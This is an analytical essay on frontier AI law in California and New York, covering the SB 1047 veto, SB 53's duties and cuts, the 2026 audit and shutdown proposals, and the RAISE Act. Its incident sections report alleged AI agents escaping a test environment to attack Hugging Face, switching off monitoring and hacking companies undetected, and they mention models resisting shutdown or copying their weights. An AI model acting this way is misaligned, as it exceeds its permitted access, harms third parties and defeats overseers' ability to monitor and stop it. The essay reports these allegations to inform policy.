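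A more charitable explanation is that the objections to the trigger and to strictness depend on each other. A crude trigger does little damage if the duty is to publish a document, because the worst outcome is needless paperwork, whereas it could block something useful if the duty is to hold back a product. Newsom could then consistently accept a threshold in SB 53 that he had rejected in SB 1047. But this explanation also makes strictness the deciding factor, since the threshold became unacceptable only because of the duties attached to it.

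Newsom also said any law had to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. The expert group he announced on the day of the veto later produced a report, so the evidence was one of the things that changed between the two bills. Transformer put it more bluntly, saying he "buckled under industry pressure". Both explanations could be true, and a veto message is a poor guide to political motives because a governor writes it to justify the decision in public.

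Amodei's letter is also relevant to what was lost with the veto. He argued that transparency was essential but that, without stronger incentives, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face only public disapproval. He wanted those incentives to come from liability, private regulators or insurance rules, and thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year even though the bill left out most of what the letter had asked for beyond transparency.

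The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, which was enough, but it had received only 48 of the 54 votes an override needed in the Assembly. Democrats held well over two-thirds of the seats in both chambers, so the kind of majority Rob Wiblin counted on in 2026 already existed in 2024, yet the legislature did not override the veto. Still, the bill had passed comfortably, and with a different governor or a weaker lobbying campaign, California's first frontier AI law might have been a strict one.

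## California's SB 53, from the expert report to its first year in force

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he announced an expert group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report's recommendations. In September, the legislature narrowed the bill to calm its opponents, and Newsom signed it on the 29th. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but under older, more general laws rather than SB 53.

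### The report behind the bill

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By November 2026 Cuéllar was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to CalMatters.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no side on any bill. It argued that if governments act before the evidence is in, their rules may turn out useless, but if they wait, it may be too late to prepare. It therefore recommended rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish more, outsiders would test their models, staff who raised concerns would have legal protection, and the government would collect reports of harm.

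A 2024 index of 14 major developers found large gaps in what they disclosed. On average, they scored 47 percent for openness about their models' risks, 31 percent for openness about how they reduced those risks, and 15 percent for openness about the models' effects once in use.

But the group called transparency "often insufficient" without some means of verification, and third-party risk assessment "essential". Developers can disclose only what they know, and nobody yet knows much about the dangers of a new technology. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own team, and have less reason to want a reassuring answer. The group pointed to oil companies, which had studied climate change internally without fully sharing their findings with policymakers. SB 53 kept most of the group's advice on publication, but by the time it passed, it contained very little of the advice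 on verification.

Another of the group's principles was that early design and governance choices can shape a field for a long time. Bommasani and colleagues cited the early internet, where initial technical decisions persisted after their risks became clear. If the same is true of AI laws, a law that starts without outside checks may stay that way. But the group also wanted lawmakers to have ways to revise thresholds, so it did not assume that the first version had to be final.

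### What a developer has to do, step by step

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), imposes duties in stages as a company trains, releases and uses a model. Once a company counts as a frontier developer, it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer must also follow its published safety framework and review it at least once a year.

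The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time with bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

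When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, a document that many developers already publish with a new model, so the extra work may be small.

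Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

All frontier developers, large or small, have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
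- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring

The fourth kind counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident violates the act but faces no civil penalty under it.

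The whistleblower rules are tougher, and employees can enforce them in court without relying on the attorney general. A judge can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. The expert group had noted that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law, which would leave a whistleblower with nothing illegal to report. SB 53 closes that gap for large developers by making it a violation not to follow their published frameworks.

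### What the bill lost on the way

The bill was at its strictest in the summer of 2025. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), set out amendments that added yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give auditing firms time to grow. The committee approved the bill 10–0. The bill was then narrowed, and the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns".

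| Subject | Summer 2025 | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Power to change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Reportable theft of weights | Any theft | Only with death or injury |
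| Reportable loss of control | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can shut a model down | No such duty |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or injuries | More than 50 |

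Only the last row shows the act becoming stricter. Other cuts came very late. A version dated 2 September, which the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) summarises, still required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about their customers, a rule left over from SB 1047.

These cuts did little to reduce trade groups' opposition. In July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed it unless amended. In September, the first two still opposed it, and the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted amendments, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Trade groups later urged Newsom to veto the bill.

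Anthropic is the only developer that the committee named as a supporter for the September hearing but not for the July one. The cuts are unlikely to explain its endorsement, since Anthropic had asked that regulators be able to update the rules, and the September version took that power away from the attorney general.

Accounts conflict on whether the other large developers opposed the law. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* lists a San Francisco Standard headline from the day of the signing that calls it "opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI". But Brookings wrote that Google and OpenAI did not oppose it. Meta called it a positive step, and the committee named no individual company among the opponents in September. The companies may have left public opposition to their trade groups.

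The cuts did not win over legislators in committee either, where the September vote was 12 to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The 59 Assembly votes were 11 more than SB 1047 had received and enough to override a veto. The much lighter bill did no better in the Senate, which had passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9. Senators had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, so their opposition grew as the bill became weaker, as it had with SB 1047.

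Before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the law firm Fisher Phillips relayed the view, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, that he was more likely to approve the bill because it replaced engineering mandates with disclosure. This is plausible for the bill's overall design. It is less convincing as a reason to leave out audits, because Newsom's own experts had called outside assessment essential and his veto of SB 1047 had not mentioned audits. He never received a version of SB 53 that required audits, so nobody can say whether he would have signed it.

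A dropped version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer every year. Losing that rulemaking power could make the law more or less durable, because an attorney general worried about AI cannot widen it without a vote, and one friendly to the industry cannot narrow it.

### The first year of compliance

Most large developers already had a safety framework when the act took effect. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Longterm Wiki also lists a separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. That companies had these documents in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed what they do. The law's main contribution was to make companies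 punishable for breaking their frameworks.

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains "legally unclear" what would count as a violation. Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety commitments may also reward vagueness. A company that promises to run five named tests before every release can face a penalty for skipping one, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "assess risks appropriately."

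In the law's first months, assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, attributed this to how recent most frameworks were, the scarcity of public information and the lack of standardised external audits. The frameworks also typically lacked the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. SB 53 requires neither numerical limits nor audits.

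The public cannot yet know how many incidents companies reported in 2026, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until 2027.

The act also relies on outsiders to notice when a developer weakens its framework. It does not require the developer to keep the old version online after publishing a new one, and no state office has to compare the two. Once a developer removes a safeguard from its framework, the attorney general can no longer penalise it for failing to apply that safeguard. San Francisco Public Press points out that companies can also redact sensitive information from their safety plans. They must describe what they redacted and keep the full text for five years.

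None of the press reports on Bonta's suit mentions an earlier penalty under SB 53. There may still have been one, although a first fine against a large AI company would probably have made the news.

### What Hugging Face showed about the incident rules

The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and lasted around two and a half days, according to the state's allegations as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control over its agents in testing, which were not necessarily cyberattacks.

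Yet few of these events clearly meet the act's definition of a critical safety incident. There are no reports that the Hugging Face attack killed or injured anyone or caused anything near $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the fourth category, deception. The state's complaint does describe behaviour of that kind. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. But OpenAI could argue that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the act does not explain how to measure such an increase.

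The July 2025 version would have made reporting much harder to avoid. It covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which a break-in at another company could well have done. It also covered any case where a model deceived its developer outside tests designed to elicit deception, without requiring proof that this increased catastrophic risk. The narrower September version therefore left out some of the events that caused the most alarm in California a year later.

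### The legal basis of Bonta's suit

Bonta filed his suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Its two claims rest on laws that apply to businesses of every kind, not on SB 53. The first alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighed its social value.

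SB 53 could still play a supporting role, because a claim that a practice is "unlawful" can rest on a violation of another statute. It is unclear whether the complaint uses SB 53 this way. The reports by IBTimes UK, the Associated Press, CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) do not mention the act. Nor did Bonta name it when he opened his investigation in September. The laws he named covered consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Politico reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A year earlier, he had also obtained binding safety commitments from OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring.

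The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 sets a money penalty for breaking its safety and reporting duties but does not provide for court orders to change how a company tests its models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state is suing to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

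SB 53 would have allowed larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 per violation that Bonta is seeking from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Under SB 53, the same incidents could bring penalties of up to $80 million, but only if every one violated the act. Courts may count violations quite differently.

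An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state's allegations were unproven when it filed the suit.

The suit partly supports the critics of light laws. In the most serious case of SB 53's first year, the attorney general sued under other laws. Ten months after the transparency law took effect, he complained that the extent of the violations was "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". But SB 53 did not block the suit. Its text says that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A light law with such a clause is less likely to shield companies from stricter rules than one that replaces other laws.

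### SB 53 and the five questions about durability

SB 53 became law and took effect on time, except for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which the law made conditional on money in the state budget. In November 2026, a new expert panel appointed by Newsom was still recommending a way to fund the cluster.

The act's content appears to have survived so far. CalMatters reported that month a 15-day reporting deadline and a definition of catastrophic risk set at 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the act Newsom signed has the same figures. The heavy losses came before passage, so measuring durability after enactment misses them.

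Congress had not displaced the act by then either, although federal challenges to state AI laws continued. A federal agency may be able to weaken it without Congress, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's federal contract. Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure rules were more likely to survive a free speech challenge if they covered facts and were not unduly burdensome. Most of SB 53 requires companies to describe their own practices, which should help it in such a case. If a court struck down one part, the act's severability clause would keep the rest in force.

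Enforcement is the act's weakest point. There is no known penalty under it, and a major lawsuit relies on other laws. But proposals to strengthen the act came quickly. Newsom's new panel recommended a 48-hour deadline for incident reports and protection for whistleblowing contractors, which the legislature had removed 14 months earlier. It also backed audits and shutdown powers. Newsom had convened the panel after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, and SB 53's first public summary of incident reports was not due until 2027. So alarm over the attacks seems to have done more to revive the dropped provisions than anything the public learned through the act.

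## California's 2026 proposals for audits and shutdown powers

Less than fourteen months after signing SB 53, Newsom published recommendations for outside audits and a shutdown capability, both of which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. This suggests that a light law doesn't necessarily prevent stricter ones, but in early December 2026 most of the new ideas were still proposals. The state had enacted two laws about AI auditors, and neither requires developers to hire one.

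Newsom signed both laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, in Executive Order N-9-26, he told a state agency to carry them out sooner and to recommend further changes. The recommendations came out in November in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The order binds only the state's own administration, and the report has no legal force unless the legislature acts on it.

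### Two laws that regulate auditors

Under AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of whether a company's AI controls meet state law from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors may not take work where a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client company in the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

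SB 813 adds a higher tier that auditors can choose to join. Auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks can become independent verification organizations, which the state approves to assess AI developers or their models. They must then report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

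SB 813 does give companies a reason to pay for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm reads this as possible protection for companies, but under this wording an audit could also help the plaintiff, for example if it found weaknesses that the company then ignored. An earlier version of the bill was friendlier to developers, with a certification scheme that might have shielded them from liability in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

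Newsom's order moved some deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must post its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. So even if the legislature made audits compulsory early in 2027, there would probably be no approved verification organizations to do them until later that year.

### Why the audits stayed voluntary

California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits but had enacted no such requirement by July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists audit requirements that legislators had removed from a health care bill, a law on companion chatbots and SB 53. The committee quoted a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups, which argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent"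 as a profession and had no common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and how, not a lack of interest in auditing.

This reading was generous, because the Chamber and TechNet also objected to SB 813, which was meant to supply those rules. TechNet said that a California standard would add to a patchwork, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes. The Chamber, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, criticized the plan for a seven-member commission to write the standards. It doubted that seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law gives the task of writing standards to the Government Operations Agency instead.

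The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, with support from the Omidyar Network, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, and McNerney agreed.

The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813, a voluntary scheme, by 31 votes to 7. The vote was similar for SB 53, a transparency law, and for the final SB 1047, which included a release ban. This suggests that strictness mattered little to most senators. It mattered more in the Assembly, where SB 53 did better than SB 1047, and probably most to the governor.

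### From the September order to the November report

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked the Government Operations Agency to consider four changes to state law with the help of national experts:

- placing verification organizations inside the offices of large frontier developers, to carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to file
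- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model

As CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Newsom's order did not itself require a kill switch, and the idea resembles the shutdown duty in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

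The agency wrote its report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman. The table compares the report's main recommendations with SB 1047 and with the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Law in December 2026 | November recommendations (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, under a plan the developer writes | Large developers must follow their own frameworks | Minimum standards that the state sets |
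| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required; auditors must register from 2029 | Ongoing assessment by state-licensed evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No duty | Tested shutdown plan, and a state power to order a shutdown |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 48 hours for most incidents |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release and most internal use | No ban | Courts could make proof of compliance a condition of further development |
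| AI that builds AI | No specific rule | Confidential summaries of the risks of internal use | Quarterly figures on computing, and a power to cap it |

On several points, the report's recommendations go further than SB 1047, which left developers to write their own safety plans and decide when to shut a model down. Under the recommendations, the state would have a part in both. According to Wiblin, who supports the plan, companies would also have to prove to evaluators that they were following the rules. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to prove a violation.

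Sources differ on which companies the standards would bind. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says "all AI companies", while Wiblin says every large frontier company. Wiblin's version fits the order better, since the order's questions concern frontier developers. The report also covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not address discrimination or job losses.

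A company that hires its own auditor can decline to hire it again. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. According to CalMatters, the report therefore recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and that it revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. A surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster.

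### How a shutdown order would work

Each company would first need its own shutdown plan, tested and checked by an independent evaluator. The tests would cover ways the plan might fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gaining access to the controls.

The state could step in when a company was not already dealing with the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. Their order would take effect at once, and the company could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had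 passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

A shutdown power only helps against dangers that someone has noticed. The preamble to Newsom's order says that AI agents had in some cases worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies. For such incidents, the proposal to report every loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, would probably matter more than the shutdown power.

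The report also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable, for example by ordering a company to reduce it from 40 percent to 15 percent. Wiblin warns that companies could evade the cap by relabelling research, so a bill would need to define AI research precisely.

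### SB 53's contribution and the effect of the attack

The order's wording is the best evidence that SB 53 made the stricter proposals possible. Its second question relies on companies already filing safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, which they do because of SB 53. Its fourth is a proposal to widen SB 53's definition of an incident. The phrase "large frontier developers" also comes from the act. Without SB 53, the state would have had nothing to verify and would have needed to write its definitions from scratch or borrow them from SB 1047.

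The involvement of the same offices is weaker evidence. Both offices behind the November report already had roles under SB 53, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025. The Government Operations Agency's role was to plan CalCompute, but it is an obvious place to put such work, and SB 1047 would have given it the same task, according to LegiPlex.

There is little sign that the information companies filed under SB 53 influenced the proposals. The order's preamble refers to "revelations" about AI agents hacking companies and people apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI products, but cites no filings. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports and advised on the recommendations, so the reports may have had an influence that the public cannot see.

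The push for audits began before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and before SB 53 became law. Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 and later linked it, in a press release, to the advice of Newsom's first expert group, which had called for outside evaluation. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement in May 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" and compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests. The federal discussion draft published that month included twice-yearly audits, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

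After the attack, the proposals became much stricter. SB 813 was voluntary when the Assembly committee considered it on 1 July and still voluntary when Newsom signed it. The legislature did not make audits compulsory in the roughly six weeks it had left after the attack, though that is very little time to rewrite a bill at the end of a session. The September order added compulsory verification and the kill switch, and the November report added the state's own shutdown power and the cap on AI research. The governor's office justified the report by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The order's request for a definition that covers "recently reported incidents" also suggests that officials saw the gap in SB 53 because of the attacks.

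Evidence about voters is less clear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in the November midterms said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But data centers raise separate concerns, and the vote came after Newsom issued his order. His own ambitions may also have mattered. He was widely expected to run for president, and he launched the report in Washington and used it to attack President Trump's approach. His term ends in January, so he could recommend a shutdown power without having to sign one into law.

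SB 53 seems to explain much of the proposals' form, and the attacks seem to explain most of their strictness. SB 53 was convenient but perhaps not essential to the proposals, since SB 1047 had already provided a text with audits, a shutdown duty and 72-hour reports.

Part of the critics' argument still holds up. A commentary in Tech Policy Press (2025) predicted that the first expert report would stall bills on AI liability until at least 2026, because it barely discussed the subject and carried the governor's endorsement. Neither Newsom's summary of the 2026 recommendations nor CalMatters' list of them includes new liability for harm. The recommendations do include outside assessment, which the first report had called essential. This suggests that what the experts left out in 2025 may have limited the later debate more than anything in SB 53. However, the shutdown power and the cap on AI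 research don't fit that pattern.

### Who would have to pass it

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports the pledge and Newsom's request that Washington adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum standard. Becerra also welcomed the proposals on standards and independent verification, but Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on AI research. Legislators may drop the cap first if they need to narrow the bill.

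Industry reacted more favorably than in 2024, at least to audits. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the Illinois law, and Wiblin says their chief executives had called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had earlier held that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's first expert group, said the company was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. His statement did not endorse the shutdown power or the cap. Companies that accept evaluators could still fight a rule that lets officials stop a model or limit their research, and trade groups had opposed even the voluntary SB 813.

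Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but Scott Wiener would not be among them because he had won a seat in Congress. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin considers that too late because he thinks AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027.

An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 53 had that much support in its final votes, but SB 1047 did not. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority, but the law would not take effect until about three months after the session ended. The urgency measure would be faster but may produce a weaker law, because supporters would have to win over legislators who voted for SB 53 but not for SB 1047.

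### Legal risks

The shutdown power is the part most open to a due process challenge, because the state would stop a company's product before a court had heard from the company. The limits in the report seem designed to meet this objection. American courts have long allowed officials to act first and hold a hearing afterwards in real emergencies, such as when they destroy spoiled food. A state that used the power on thin evidence would have a much weaker defence.

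Companies could argue that a cap on computing regulates activity beyond California's borders, since a company based in San Francisco may do its research on machines in other states. Wiblin thinks the laws could reach any company that does business in California, within some limits, and that developers could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. Companies might also challenge the quarterly figures on computing on free speech grounds, though the figures would go to the state and, like most of what SB 53 requires, would be factual.

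## New York's RAISE Act, rewritten to match SB 53

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators had agreed to replace most of its text with California's. They did so in early 2026, and the final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 did not keep Newsom from proposing stricter rules in California a year later, but it gave Hochul the wording to replace stricter rules that New York's legislature had already passed.

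### What the legislature passed

The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had conceded a good deal before the vote. The bill they introduced in March 2025, available on the New York State Senate's website, required yearly independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, so a company that had spent $2 billion could have owed $100 million. The limit for later violations was 15 percent.

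The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no audit requirement or whistleblower section, and it capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) wrongly list a yearly audit among the original act's duties. The legislature had dropped the audit by June, so Hochul did not remove it.

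The June bill still went well beyond disclosure. A large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The ban on releasing dangerous models also covered a company's own use of them, except for training, testing or legal compliance, much as SB 1047's did. But the bill had no shutdown requirement, which puts it somewhere between SB 1047 and SB 53 in strictness.

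### Signing a bill on condition that it changes

Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as the legislature had written it. A New York governor can also bargain over a bill that has already passed, through what are called chapter amendments. MultiState describes the procedure, which depends mostly on custom:

1. The legislature passes a bill but usually holds on to it until the governor asks for it. The deadline for signing starts only on delivery. The RAISE Act passed in June and reached Hochul in December.
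2. The governor's office sends the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline, and the two sides negotiate.
3. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill unchanged.
4. Legislative leaders then introduce a second bill that makes the agreed changes to the first.

No law requires legislators to carry out the fourth step, but they do. MultiState notes that no legislature has broken such a deal, so the consequences of breaking one are unknown.

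The governor has most of the leverage because she can veto the bill if the talks fail. Hochul vetoed or negotiated changes to 228 bills in 2025, or 27 percent of the total. RiverheadLOCAL's *Gov. Kathy Hochul vetoes bill* (2025) describes overrides as unheard of in Albany, even for bills that passed unanimously. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) reports that no party held the two-thirds of the State Senate needed for an override.

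The procedure has weakened other pioneering laws. New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes the country's first bill to ban the sale of certain pesticides and seeds coated with them. After the state's main farming lobby objected, Hochul's office negotiated a waiver for farmers facing particular pests. One critic complained that a private compromise on such a novel law had created a flawed model.

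Chapter amendments also make the record easy to misread. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the statute Hochul signed in December was still the June text, including its tests based on computing costs. That text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, and Hochul did not sign the amendments until 27 March, so on a literal reading the strict version was in force for about a week. This had little practical effect because everyone involved had known since December that the amendments were coming.

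### The redline and what legislators won back

Hochul's first offer, in the week of 8 December, would have weakened the bill more than the final deal did. Two people who had seen the redline told Lapowsky that it replaced the whole bill with SB 53, with minimal changes (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same. The offer gave companies 15 days to report incidents and capped every fine at $1 million.

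About ten days later, legislators had won back the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office with wider powers than California's. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they failed to keep the release ban or the test based on computing costs.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 | Enacted in March 2026 |
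|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | No release or general internal use of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | None |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
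| Enforcing office | Attorney general, who shares reports with the homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New office takes reports and writes rules; attorney general sues for penalties |

The last two columns nearly match because the legislature passed the amendments it had agreed to. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports that the Senate voted 58 to 1 for them in January 2026.

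The sponsors kept the reporting deadline but lost much of what companies had to report, so the rule is less of a victory for them than it looks in the table. The June bill covered theft of a model's weights, failures of important controls and models acting on their own initiative, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law copies California's definition, which counts thefts and most losses of control only if they cause death or injury. The June definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, though OpenAI might have disputed that a break-in at another company showed a higher risk of mass harm.

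The June bill also let the attorney general seek injunctions, but the final one provides only for money penalties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use older laws to seek changes in how OpenAI tests its models, and New York's attorney general would now have to do the same.

The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A startup that had spent $300 million on training but had little revenue would have faced every duty in the June version. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty for failing to do so.

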